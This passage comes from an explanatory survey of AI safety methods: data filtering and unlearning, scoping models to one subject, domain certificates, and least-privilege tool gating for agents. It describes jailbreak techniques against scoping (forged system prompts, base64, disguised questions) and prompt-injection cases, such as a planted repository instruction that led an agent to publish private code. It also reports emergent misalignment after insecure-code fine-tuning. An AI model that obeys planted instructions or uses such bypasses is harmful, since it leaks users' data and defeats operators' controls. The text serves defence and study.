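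- Text with a "dangerous" label changes only the reserved parameters.
- Text with a confident "safe" label passes through the model with the reserved parameters set to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- Text with no clear label can change everything.
- After training, the developers set the reserved parameters to zero for good.

Once the reserved part of the model has begun to handle a subject, training on unlabelled text about it mostly changes that same part. Labelling mistakes therefore do less damage than they do with a filter, which would let the unlabelled text through.

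Shilov and colleagues removed biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Their method needed about 6 percent more compute to reach the same general knowledge. Restoring biology to the ordinary model's level took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning, compared with 13 million after RMU. A model trained on strictly filtered data also needed 92 million tokens, but the filter had removed medicine, chemistry and earth science along with biology.

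A model with several reserved parts can serve several purposes. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave a model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The provider switches modules on or off for each deployment, so a vaccine laboratory could have virology and a shop could have none of the four. Roland and colleagues compare this to least privilege, the rule that a program holds only the rights its current task needs. Their method produces five versions in one training run, while filtering would require five runs, and the results were close to those of filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters. The provider still holds the complete model and has to guard it.

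Both methods require training from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma et al., 2026) presents a method for finished mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small networks called experts and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The method adds new experts, trains the router to send dangerous text to them, lets that text change only the new experts, and then removes them. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model with about 35 billion parameters, removing the new experts lowered accuracy on WMDP-Bio by 48.4 points and changed a general knowledge score by less than 3 points.

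After 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy rose from 32.4 to 42.8 percent. With the best unlearning method, it rose from 44.1 to 78.3 percent, close to the original model's 83.2. But the procedure puts the extra experts back for this fine-tuning and removes them again at the end. A developer still preparing a model for release can do this, but the result is much weaker evidence about what happens when an outsider fine-tunes the released version, which has no extra experts to absorb the dangerous text.

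### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

The documents that a filter removes can also serve as negative examples. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, alternate ordinary training with steps in the opposite direction. In simplified form, with weights $\theta$, step size $\eta$ and a strength setting $c$, the two kinds of step are

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L_{\text{kept}} \qquad\qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta \, \nabla L_{\text{removed}}$$

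where $\nabla L$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. An ordinary step makes the model better at predicting the kept text, and a suppression step makes it worse at predicting the removed text.

Medicine again stood in for dangerous knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi removed the most medical documents, up to 20 percent of all tokens, and took one suppression step on the most medical of these after every 50 ordinary steps. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed to train on before it predicted such papers as well as an ordinary model. At about 1 billion parameters, the model needed 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone and 2.09 million after filtering with suppression, over 20 times as many. It needed 0.23 million after token filtering and 0.15 million after document filtering followed by RMU. At 113 million parameters, suppression only tripled the number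 of tokens needed. Suppression hardly changed loss on general text, but loss on biology questions rose by 0.59, compared with 0.44 for filtering alone.

A model's score before an attack is a poor guide to how long suppression of its knowledge will last. Training software keeps running averages of past steps. When ordinary and suppression steps shared these averages, the model performed far worse on medicine at the end of pretraining than with separate averages, but nearly all of that difference disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning. Sharing the averages also severely damaged the model's performance on biology.

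The factor of 20 also starts from a small base. Two million tokens is the length of perhaps twenty novels and 0.010 percent of the model's pretraining data. Glarou and Jaggi defeated every method with the attacks they ran, and they pretrained each model only once.

| Study | Subject left out | Largest model (parameters) | Fine-tuning results |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology related to weapons | 6.9 billion | Document filtering: resistance up to 305 million tokens |
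| Shilov and colleagues | Biology | 254 million | Filtering: recovery after 85–92 million tokens; reserved parameters: 92 million; RMU: 13 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine | 1 billion | Filtering: recovery after 0.10 million tokens; with suppression: 2.09 million |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | 3 billion | Filtering: recovery within 1.4 billion tokens |

The amount of fine-tuning that filtering alone withstood ranges from a hundred thousand tokens to hundreds of millions. The studies used different subjects, model sizes and learning rates, and different tests of whether a model had regained the knowledge. Matching an ordinary model's loss on medical papers may be much easier than answering questions on weapons-related biology. The numbers are useful for comparing methods within one study, but they don't support a general claim that filtering withstands any particular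 amount of fine-tuning.

### Knowledge that returns through the context

A model answers from both its weights and its context, the text in front of it during a session. Information left out of the weights can still reach the model through the context. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. In the closed-book version the model saw only the question, and in the open-book version it also saw the abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models did well on the open-book questions, which shows that they could still read and reason about facts they hadn't learned in training.

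If $K_w$ is the knowledge in the weights and $K_c$ is everything the deployment can put into the context, then the knowledge available to the deployment is at least

$$K_w \cup K_c$$

Removing a fact from the model's weights ($K_w$) makes no difference if the same fact is in its context ($K_c$), so the value of filtering depends on limits on retrieval. A filtered model with no search tool and no outside documents keeps most of the benefit, but one with a web browser keeps it only for knowledge that is not on the web.

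O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who could find the document through the model could usually find it without the model, so the model would add little. This is convincing for a single fact on a single page, but less convincing for an agent that reads fifty papers and works out how they fit together, because the agent's help then comes from reading the papers rather than finding them.

Circuit breaking made the models worse at using dangerous text even when it was supplied to them, so it protects against some of what filtering misses. None of the combined defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. A model's ability to use supplied information can also be useful, because a provider could keep a dangerous subject out of the weights and connect a database on it only for users it trusts.

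### Abilities that overlap with wanted ones

Filtering works best on facts that appear in only a few documents. Many harmful abilities are not confined in this way. A model that can write a courteous email about a late parcel can also write a fraudulent one, and no filter could remove only the second ability.

Roland and colleagues give a small example of such overlap. They chose four topics in a collection of children's stories and trained each model without stories on at least three of them. A model that had never seen a story about deadlines still had an $r$ of 0.65 on such stories, because it had learned most of what it needed from other stories. A model can also regain missing knowledge when it is later trained on related material. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered protein model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins only, it closed 63 percent of the gap with the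 original unfiltered model on viral proteins.

Filtering training data has been less successful at preventing bad behavior than at removing factual knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues review experiments in which developers removed toxic text from the training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to prompt into misbehaving. They suspect that a model can become rude or willing to help with harmful requests without any precise knowledge, so there is no small set of documents to remove.

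### Whether the results carry over to larger models

Most of the models in these experiments are far smaller than the most capable current models. Encouragingly, Rathi and Radford, Roland and colleagues, and Maiwald and colleagues all found that filtering had a larger effect on larger models. The main reason is that a larger model trained on unfiltered data learns more from the text that the filter would have removed.

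This may not continue. Larger models learn more from each example, and Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently large one might master a subject from the few passages that a filter misses, or from a few examples in its context. Small increases in labelling errors already made their filters much less effective. The studies also disagree about how model size affects recovery of the filtered subject. As models grew, Rathi and Radford needed a smaller share of the original training to restore it, while Maiwald and colleagues needed a larger share. Several frontier developers have mentioned filtering their pretraining data, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none had published precise details of what they removed or how well it worked.

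### What the refund assistant loses

A refund assistant does not need to know virology or how to break into computers. If the shop runs it on a model without that knowledge, it still has the same number of tool sequences and pairs of tools. Even a dangerous reply remains possible in the strict sense, because the reply tool accepts any text.

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model makes it less likely to compose dangerous instructions. A customer who gets past the refusal training and asks for help with a pathogen will probably receive nonsense. They can still get a wrong refund or a false promise, since neither takes special knowledge. If the shop has kept the tool that runs programs, a model that doesn't know attack methods is less likely to invent an attack, but it could still run one that arrives ready-made in an email.

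The monotonicity that supports a proof when the shop removes a tool does not hold for training data. If $A(D)$ is the set of abilities a model acquires from data $D$, then

$$D' \subseteq D \;\not\Rightarrow\; A(D') \subseteq A(D)$$

After Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data, the largest protein models became slightly better at one task on non-viral proteins, perhaps because more of the training went to the remaining proteins. A reviewer can confirm that the filter dropped every document with two listed keywords, or that the reserved parameters are all zero. Neither check proves that the model lacks the knowledge, which it may have learned from other text or stored in other parameters.

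Only tests can settle whether the removed knowledge can be recovered, and one failed attack doesn't rule out that another would succeed. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, one common training algorithm recovered nothing from any of the unlearned models, although other algorithms did. An evaluator who had tried only that algorithm would have passed every model. The refund assistant's safety analysis can use such tests to assign dangerous replies a lower probability, but it must still include them.

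## Holding a general model to one subject

Few organizations can train a model from scratch, so most will rent or download a general one that can write poems, explain physics and debug code. Scoping means getting such a model to answer requests on chosen subjects and refuse all others. A scoped model still has the unwanted knowledge, unlike a model trained without it, so scoping is usually used in addition to other safeguards.

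### Instructions, training and probes

*Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) compared the main methods on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The simplest is a system prompt, an instruction that the operator places before every user's request. The study's prompt listed the permitted tasks and told the model to reply "I cannot answer that" to anything else. The other methods also need examples of wanted and unwanted requests.

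- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to answer the wanted requests and give a fixed refusal to the rest.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) shows the model a good and a bad reply to each request and trains it to favour the good one.
- Circuit breaking, applied here to unwanted requests, typically makes the model repeat a few meaningless words.
- A probe is a small separate classifier that reads the model's internal signals and decides whether to accept the request. The model itself stays as it was.

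In one experiment, Yunis and colleagues used six kinds of language task, such as summarizing news, as the wanted requests, and arithmetic problems and program execution as the unwanted ones. They then tried kinds of request from neither set, such as general knowledge questions.

| Method (Mistral-7B) | Wanted requests refused | Unfamiliar off-topic requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt alone | 10% | 42% |
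| Supervised fine-tuning | 1% | 28% |
| DPO | 1% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breaking | 7% | 54% |
| Circuit breaking | 10% | 79% |
| Probe | 19% | 91% |

The fine-tuned model refused 95 percent of requests of the kinds it had learned to refuse, but it refused fewer unfamiliar kinds of unwanted requests than the model did with the system prompt alone. It had apparently learned to recognize arithmetic rather than the limits of its own subject. Fine-tuning did much better in tests with more varied examples of unwanted requests, and most methods worked well with as few as 128 examples.

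Yunis and colleagues also attacked Mistral-7B, assuming the attacker could edit only the user's message. They inserted a false system prompt that permitted the forbidden subject, opened with an innocent exchange before the forbidden request, and had a second model rewrite a request repeatedly until it succeeded. The system prompt and supervised fine-tuning resisted these attacks poorly. Circuit breaking and the probe did better, although the probe still refused legitimate requests, and no method was close to perfect. One likely reason circuit breaking did better is that it changed the model's internal signals throughout the prompt, while fine-tuning and DPO changed them only near the end.

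Some of these successful attacks may have achieved little. The test counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a word such as "cannot" near the start or broke down into repetition. By this measure, requests written in base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits, got past every method, but the replies were mostly invalid code or generic phrases such as "Hello world!"

Newer models follow system prompts better, though not uniformly. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) used system prompts to turn each model they tested into 21 agents with narrow jobs, such as helping bank customers. They asked the agents multiple-choice questions on unrelated subjects, first plainly and then rewritten by another model to look like part of the agent's job. In English, Llama-3.3 (70B) refused 69.7 percent of the plain questions but only 4.2 percent of the disguised ones.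 GPT-5 refused 98.4 and 63.4 percent. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused at least 95 percent of both, and current models from the same developers may do better still.

After a Llama-3.3 agent for personnel questions had answered one disguised off-topic question, its refusal rate on others fell from 68.9 to 2.8 percent. Adding a reminder of the system prompt after each user message raised Llama-3.3's refusals of disguised questions from 4.2 to 85.4 percent across all the agents, but the same reminder made Gemma-3 (27B) refuse most legitimate questions. Even the high refusal rates cover only one set of disguises, and Lei and colleagues found another disguise that got ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to answer an off-topic coding question.

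### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning a model for one task can change how it behaves on others. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security flaws. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the model then expressed a willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world when asked questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Its rate was 20 percent on eight questions that the experimenters had picked because the answers were interesting, and 6 percent on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

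Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models. They compared a copy of each model fine-tuned on insecure code with a copy fine-tuned on secure code, to separate the effect of the code's flaws from the effects of fine-tuning in general. The models completed 240 neutral sentences, including "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A DeepSeek model trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the copy trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

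GPT-4o again became misaligned, with deception rising by 23.1 percentage points. Only two of the 12 open-weight models became misaligned in both of their training runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others became misaligned in one of their two runs. The effect seems to be more common in larger models, which businesses are also likely to prefer for their other abilities.

Stopping the training early helped, because the affected models had learned on average 93 percent of the coding task before the misalignment appeared. In five of seven affected runs, the experimenters could avoid the misalignment while keeping at least 90 percent of the skill. Early stopping may hide the problem in some models without removing it. Under adversarial prompts, an early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing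 Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a similar result for three mitigations that developers use in production, which reduced the misalignment but did not prevent it in particular contexts, including after harmless prompts.

Other replications also found the effect, but their results differ on how robust it is. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that it depends heavily on superficial features of the training data. Once they controlled for response length, they also lost most of the rapid recovery of good behaviour that earlier work had suggested a little retraining could produce. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found broad misalignment that varied from question to question. They tried several training schedules, and none clearly produced better behaviour for a similar training loss.

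A shop that fine-tunes a model on courteous, honest emails has less reason to worry than one whose old emails are full of false excuses for refusing refunds. But harmless data don't remove the risk entirely. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an experiment in which ordinary fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51 percent. Because training on one subject can affect a model's behaviour on others, the shop would have to retest the model on subjects the training didn't cover.

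### A check outside the model

*Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) describes a domain certificate, a proven upper limit on the probability of a given off-topic output that holds for every input. The limit does not rely on the general model's behaviour. The paper's algorithm, VALID, uses a general model $L$ and a much smaller guide model $G$ trained only on the permitted subject.

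1. $L$ reads the prompt $x$ and proposes an answer $y$, which is $N$ tokens long. The program records $L(y|x)$, the probability that $L$ gave to this exact answer.
2. The program computes $G(y)$, the probability that the guide would write the same answer. The guide never sees the prompt.
3. The answer passes if

$$\log_2 \frac{L(y|x)}{G(y)} \le kN$$

where $k$ is a strictness setting chosen in advance. A smaller $k$ is stricter.

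4. If the answer fails, $L$ tries again. After $T$ failed tries the program replies that it abstains.

The test measures how much more probable an answer is under the general model $L$ than under the small specialist guide. An answer about the permitted subject should be fairly probable under both. A tax-fraud recipe may be probable under $L$ after a clever prompt, but it is still very improbable under a guide trained only on medical text. The allowance grows with $N$ because the guide usually gives even a good answer slightly less probability per token than $L$ does, and these differences add up.

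The limit follows in three steps. First, an answer that passes must satisfy the test, which rearranges to

$$L(y|x) \le 2^{kN} \, G(y)$$

Second, $L(y|x)$ is also the probability that $L$ proposes $y$ on a given try. Each try therefore delivers $y$ with probability at most $2^{kN} G(y)$, or with probability zero if $y$ fails the test. Third, there are at most $T$ tries, so the probability $M(y|x)$ that the complete system delivers $y$ satisfies

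$$M(y|x) \le 2^{kN} \cdot T \cdot G(y)$$

The prompt $x$ does not appear on the right-hand side. An attacker can change $L(y|x)$, but the guide does not take the prompt as input, and the operator has already fixed $k$ and $T$. If the attacker's prompt makes $L$ more likely to produce the forbidden answer, the ratio also rises, and once it exceeds the threshold, the program blocks the answer every time.

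Emde and colleagues illustrate this with the answer "The cow drinks milk". A prompt that tells $L$ to repeat the sentence makes it very probable, so it is easy to reject. If the prompt instead asks which animal drinks milk, the sentence might be accepted, but only because $L$ would rarely give that answer. The best an attacker can do is find a prompt that keeps the answer's probability just under the threshold.

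Suppose the shop sets $k = 5$ and $T = 4$, and consider an off-topic answer of 20 tokens to which the guide gives an average probability of 1/1,024 ($2^{-10}$) per token. The limit is

$$2^{5 \times 20} \times 4 \times (2^{-10})^{20} = 2^{100} \times 2^{2} \times 2^{-200} = 2^{-98} \approx 3 \times 10^{-30}$$

For a 20-token answer about a late parcel, the guide might give each token a probability of 1/8. The same formula then gives an upper bound of $2^{42}$. Since no probability can exceed 1, this bound doesn't restrict the answer, which is what the shop would want.

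### Results on three subjects

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. The general models had 2 billion parameters in the first two tests and 8 billion in the third, and the guides had between 34 and 184 million parameters. When $k$ was set so that the system rejected 10 percent of on-topic answers, at least 95 percent of the off-topic samples in each test had a limit below $10^{-10}$.

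In the medical test, the median limit for an off-topic answer was about $10^{24}$ times lower than the probability the general model assigned to it under an ordinary prompt. The reductions were even larger for Shakespeare and computer science news. These comparisons probably understate the benefit, because an adversarial prompt could have made the unprotected model more likely to give the answer.

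The system rejects more good answers as the limit tightens. The unrestricted model scored 73.4 percent on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. The restricted system scored 66.7 percent when every sampled off-topic answer had to have a limit of at most $10^{-5}$, and 47.7 percent at $10^{-10}$. In a separate test, allowing five tries instead of one roughly halved the wrongful rejections over much of the range of $k$ and multiplied the limit by only five.

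The guide has to be trained on the style of the answers as well as their subject. On medical questions from a general exam collection, the system scored 37.1 percent with a limit of 1, which alone rules nothing out, and 14.1 percent with a limit of $10^{-10}$. The guide had trained on PubMedQA and classed many of the exam answers as out of domain. A shop could have the same problem if customers began asking about a new product line.

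### One wording at a time

The certificate limits each forbidden answer separately. Emde and colleagues give the example of an operator who receives 10 requests a second and can tolerate one off-topic response a year. They recommend a limit of about $10^{-9}$. Ten requests a second come to about 315 million a year, so the expected number of times the system delivers any one particular answer is

$$315{,}000{,}000 \times 10^{-9} \approx 0.3$$

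This is less than once a year, but the limit applies only to one exact sequence of words. If a piece of tax-fraud advice has 30 places where either of two words would do, it has $2^{30}$ versions, slightly over a billion. Limits of $10^{-9}$ on each version add up to more than 1, so they guarantee nothing about the advice as a whole. An operator who wants at most one off-topic response a year needs a limit on the total probability of all off-topic responses.

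Emde and colleagues acknowledge that adding up the limits would give such a total, but they consider the sum intractable because nobody can list every forbidden answer. Instead, they use the highest limit in a finite sample, which is proven to hold for the sampled answers but is only an estimate for the rest.

The total could still be small, since most answers have limits far below the highest one. But proving it would be very hard. For all forbidden answers of length $N$, the individual limits add up to

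$$2^{kN} \cdot T \cdot G(F_N)$$

where $G(F_N)$ is the probability that the guide itself writes some forbidden answer of that length. With the shop's settings and 20 tokens, a total below $10^{-9}$ requires $G(F_N)$ to be below about $2 \times 10^{-40}$. Sampling the guide's output could never confirm so small a number.

The limit is also weak for short answers. If $g$ is the guide's average probability per token, the limit equals $T(2^k g)^N$, which shrinks with length only when $g$ is below $2^{-k}$. For a single token with $g = 1/1{,}024$, the shop's limit is 1/8. An attacker might therefore request a forbidden text one word at a time and repeat each request until it succeeds. The medical experiments concentrated on answers of at least 10 tokens, so they provide little evidence about short answers.

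### On topic and still wrong

Because the guide doesn't receive the prompt, it can approve an answer that seems on topic by itself but responds to an off-topic question. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax assistant for which "Once a year" is a good answer to a question about filing a return. The system might accept the same answer to a question about how often to shower. Training the general model to repeat the subject of the question would help, since the answer given to the guide would then include the word "shower".

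A small guide also captures little of what a sentence means, so it may give similar probabilities to a correct sentence and its opposite. For example, "Take this with food" and "Do not take this with food" are both medical text. The theorem assumes nothing about how the general model $L$ behaves, so it holds even if fine-tuning has made $L$ broadly misaligned, but a misaligned model can do harm without leaving the subject.

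The shop's guide has learned to treat sentences like "Your £500 refund is on its way" as typical, whether or not the customer is owed anything. If the guide has also learned the format of the assistant's tool requests, the check will probably let through a request to pay £500 to the wrong customer, because that request is on topic too.

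## Giving an agent only the tools a task needs

Checking the topic of an agent's answer can't stop a refund to the wrong customer, but the program that carries out the agent's requests can refuse to pay it. That program needs a rule for what to refuse, and computer security has one that Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, called least privilege: every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from accidents and errors. It also leaves fewer privileged programs that can interact, much as cutting an agent's tools from 40 to 4 leaves fewer pairs of tools to review.

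Few organizations follow the rule closely. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite an analysis of cloud systems in which accounts used only 1 percent of their permissions. Their main example is a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store code in project folders called repositories. One common type of access token gives the assistant about 40 tools in every repository its user can reach, and 16 of those tools can change things. Summarizing one project's open issues takes two read-only tools in one repository. In a reported attack, an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. A read-only token for one repository would have prevented this. But the user's next task might be to fix some code, which requires permission to write.

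### Four levels of restriction

An operator can restrict an agent's tools at four levels:

- which tools appear in the list the model sees
- whether the agent may call a particular tool at the current step
- which arguments the call may have
- what the agent passes on to a sub-agent, a second agent that does part of the task for it

The shop's list has to include the refund tool, but the agent can still misuse it by issuing a refund before anyone has looked up the order, or by refunding far more than the customer paid, such as £5,000 for a pair of socks.

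In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) recommend deciding whether to allow each call as it is made, instead of granting broad trust at the start. A valid login shows only which agent is calling, so the program also has to check whose authority the agent is using, for which task and on which object. Authority should not grow when one party delegates to another. Under the rule in Muruaga's gateway, for example, a sub-agent that drafts the shop's replies would have no refund tool.

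Taking a tool away does not erase what the agent has already read with it. Parkinson and colleagues therefore propose that the system record which of three things an agent has had access to during a session: untrusted text, sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change things. An agent may have at most two of these, and sub-agents inherit the record, so delegating does not clear it. Nobody has tested how well this works in practice. The proposal would also forbid the refund assistant in its present form, because it reads customers' emails, opens their records and sends money.

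### Hiding a tool and blocking a call to it

An operator can hide a tool by leaving it out of the list that the program gives the model, or block a call by having the program refuse to carry it out. Hiding alone does not limit what an agent can do, because a model can request a tool that nobody offered it. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, found that Llama-3.1-8B did this in 96 of 544 test scenarios, typically after another tool had returned an error. The tools it requested did not exist, but if one of the names had matched a hidden function that the program would still run, the call would have worked. An attacker who knows the name of such a function could try to trigger a call by putting the name in an email that the agent reads.

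Blocking a tool gives the same guarantee whether or not the model can see it. Hiding the tool as well shortens the prompt and keeps the model from wasting steps on calls that will fail. In one benchmark, listing all 100 tools used about 22 times as many tokens per task as listing only those the agent needed next. An operator can combine hiding and blocking by having the program refuse any call to a tool that was not on the latest list shown to the model. Hiding works only on whole tools, so a refund tool that may pay £50 but not £500 has to stay visible, and the program has to check the amount in each call.

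### An algorithm that chooses the visible tools

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* presents Risk-Aware Causal Gating (June 2026), an algorithm that draws up a new list of tools the agent may see before every step. It compares the state $s$, the set of facts established so far, with the goal, the set of facts the task is meant to establish. Somebody has to write a contract for each tool in advance, listing the facts the tool needs, the facts it produces, its risk level, and any authorization facts that must be in the state before the agent may see the tool.

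Tools that only read have low risk. Tools that make reversible changes have medium risk, and tools whose effects are irreversible, visible to outsiders or transfer money have high risk. The refund assistant's contracts might look like this:

| Tool | Needs | Produces | Risk | Authorization fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | Sender's address | Order found, recipient confirmed | Low | None |
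| Check refund policy | Order found | Refund approved | Low | None |
| Issue refund | Order found | Refund issued | High | Refund approved |
| Send reply | Refund issued | Reply sent | High | Recipient confirmed |

Before each step the algorithm does the following.

1. If the state already contains the goal, it shows no tools.
2. Otherwise it searches for the route to the goal with the lowest score, where

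$$\text{score} = \text{number of steps} + \lambda \times \text{total risk}$$

Each low-risk tool adds 0 to the total risk, each medium-risk tool adds 1 and each high-risk tool adds 4. The operator sets $\lambda$, which determines how many extra steps are worth taking to avoid a risky tool.

3. It takes the tools on that route that the agent could use now. Call this set $F$.
4. It applies the gate, which removes every medium-risk or high-risk tool whose authorization facts $\alpha_t$ are not all in the state:

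$$\text{visible tools} = \{\, t \in F : t \text{ has low risk, or } \alpha_t \subseteq s \,\}$$

5. If no tool is left, it shows the lowest-risk trusted tool that can establish a missing authorization fact. If no such tool exists, it shows nothing risky and asks for outside help.

For a refund request, the assistant first sees only the order lookup. The shortest route then leads to the refund tool, but the gate removes that tool because the fact "refund approved" is missing, so step 5 shows the policy check instead. If the check approves the refund, the assistant sees the refund tool and then the reply tool. If it does not, no other tool can establish the fact, and the case goes to a member of staff. Engineers call this failing closed, meaning that the system does not act when authorization is missing.

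The gate also makes the policy check required. In the earlier invented example, the assistant sometimes skipped this check. Requiring it would lower the rate of wrong refunds from 1.9 to 1 percent, if the check is as reliable for the refunds where the assistant used to skip it as it is for the others.

The choice of $\lambda$ matters when a dangerous tool offers a shortcut. A safe route that is $d$ steps longer than a route with one high-risk tool has the lower score if

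$$\lambda > \frac{d}{4}$$

so a setting just above 1.25 favours safe routes that are up to five steps longer. In the paper's tests, a setting that was too low did not expose any unauthorized tools, because the gate still removed them. Instead the algorithm kept choosing shortcuts that the gate then closed. At $\lambda = 0.5$ it wrongly blocked half of the tasks that called for an authorized risky action.

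### How the gate performed

The benchmark has 182 tasks and 100 simulated tools for email, calendars and files. In 80 of the tasks, a dangerous tool looks useful before the agent is authorized to use it. The experimenters attacked each of these 80 with three wordings of a planted instruction. In the main test, the agent was a simple program that followed the instruction whenever the relevant tool was visible to it, which is the worst case for any defence.

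| Tools shown | Visible medium-risk and high-risk tools per step | Unauthorized exposures per task | Injection success |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 26.00 | 76.16 | 1.00 |
| Ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 5.51 | 1.00 |
| Any the agent could use now | 1.51 | 3.11 | 0.75 |
| Only those needed next | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Those needed next, with the gate ($\lambda = 2$) | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The agent completed every task under all five methods. Showing it only the tools needed next accounts for nearly all of the drop in visible risky tools from 26 to 0.18. The gate lowered the count only from 0.20 to 0.18, but the few exposures it removed had let a quarter of the attacks succeed.

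The zero in the last row follows from the design. An agent cannot use a tool that the program will not run, so the test shows little more than that the software works as specified. The 0.25 in the row above also reflects the benchmark's design, since 20 of the 80 tasks offered a dangerous shortcut. Seven commercial and open models, including Claude Opus 4, produced exactly the same 0.25 and 0. This agreement is probably weaker evidence than it seems, because the test software forced the model to choose a tool where possible, and the dangerous one may have been the only tool on the list. The paper reports no results on an independent collection of attacks such as AgentDojo.

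The guarantee also depends on what can establish an authorization fact. Confirmation from the user or a check by the system is acceptable, but text copied from an email is not. When the experimenters let planted text set these facts, injection success returned to 0.25, so the gate gave no protection beyond filtering by need. The benchmark's own contracts are rather lenient, since they treat "deletion approved" as established once the agent has read the email, whether or not anybody wants it deleted. The gate also doesn't check arguments, so once the shop's refund tool is visible, the agent can still enter the wrong amount.

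### Building on permissions that services already define

Writing contracts for hundreds of tools is laborious, but many online services have already grouped theirs. When a user connects an app to a Google account, Google asks the user to approve one or more scopes. Each scope allows a fixed set of methods, which are single operations such as reading a calendar's title. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, use these sets to arrange an application's scopes into a hierarchy. If the first scope allows the methods $O_1$ and the second allows $O_2$, the first belongs below the second when

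$$O_1 \subset O_2$$

The sets are a better guide than the names. In Outlook, "Mail.Read" sounds like a part of "Mail.ReadWrite", but it is not.

The agent submits a plan, and a solver looks for the cheapest scopes that cover it:

$$\text{minimize } \sum_v n_v x_v$$

Here $x_v$ is 1 if the solver chooses scope $v$ and 0 otherwise, and $n_v$ is the number of methods the scope allows. At least one chosen scope must allow each method in the plan. Picking the narrowest scope for each method separately doesn't always give the smallest total. For example, one method might be available under a scope of three methods or a scope of eight, and another only under the scope of eight. Picking separately would select both scopes, for a total of 11, although the larger scope alone would allow both methods with a total of 8. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods are available by more than one route through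 the hierarchy.

If the plan needs scopes that the user has not granted, MiniScope prompts the user, who can allow each scope once, for the session, or always. It then checks every call and attaches the user's real credentials only to permitted calls, so the agent never holds the credentials.

In tests on invented requests for ten real applications, MiniScope increased the time per request by 1 to 6 percent. Zhu and colleagues also asked language models to choose the scopes. Commercial models found the smallest sufficient set in 70 to 83 percent of cases, and open models in 20 to 34 percent. People make the same mistake, and six of the connectors that linked ChatGPT and Claude to other services requested more access than their functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested scopes covering 50 methods when 32 would have been enough. The extra methods included ones for changing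 and deleting messages, although the interface described the connector as read-only. OpenAI and Anthropic may have corrected these settings since 2025.

Counting the methods an agent can call gives a method that deletes a calendar the same weight as one that reads it, though Zhu and colleagues note that an operator can assign different weights. Permissions also don't restrict how an agent acts within a scope. An agent with permission to send Slack messages can typically message anyone in the workspace, so a planted instruction could change the recipient without triggering a new permission request.

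### Rules that cover the arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that controls which tools an agent can call and what arguments it can pass to them. Each rule in a policy names a tool and sets conditions on calls to it. For the shop, one rule might allow the refund tool only for order 4471 and amounts up to £50. The system blocks any call that matches no rule and returns an explanation, so the agent can try something else.

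A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice emailed. The first policy allows only a search for that email. One item on the list is to send a summary of recent emails over Slack, so the model proposes adding tools for reading mail, looking up the user's Slack name and posting a message. Once the agent finds the name, the model narrows the posting rule to messages sent to that name. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so the program blocks the call.

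The model that updates the policy reads the same planted text, and it might be fooled into adding the missing rule. Progent therefore passes every update to a solver, a program that can work out whether one set of conditions lies entirely within another. If $P$ is the set of calls that the current policy allows and $P'$ the set under the new one, the update takes effect automatically only when

$$P' \subseteq P$$

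Progent's automatic updates rely on monotonicity. Other updates require approval. The operator decides whether a person reviews them or the system refuses them all. Progent can also approve them all automatically, but this would give up the protection.

Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on ASB, another public benchmark. The agents remained about as useful as before. Only 6 percent of the policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval.

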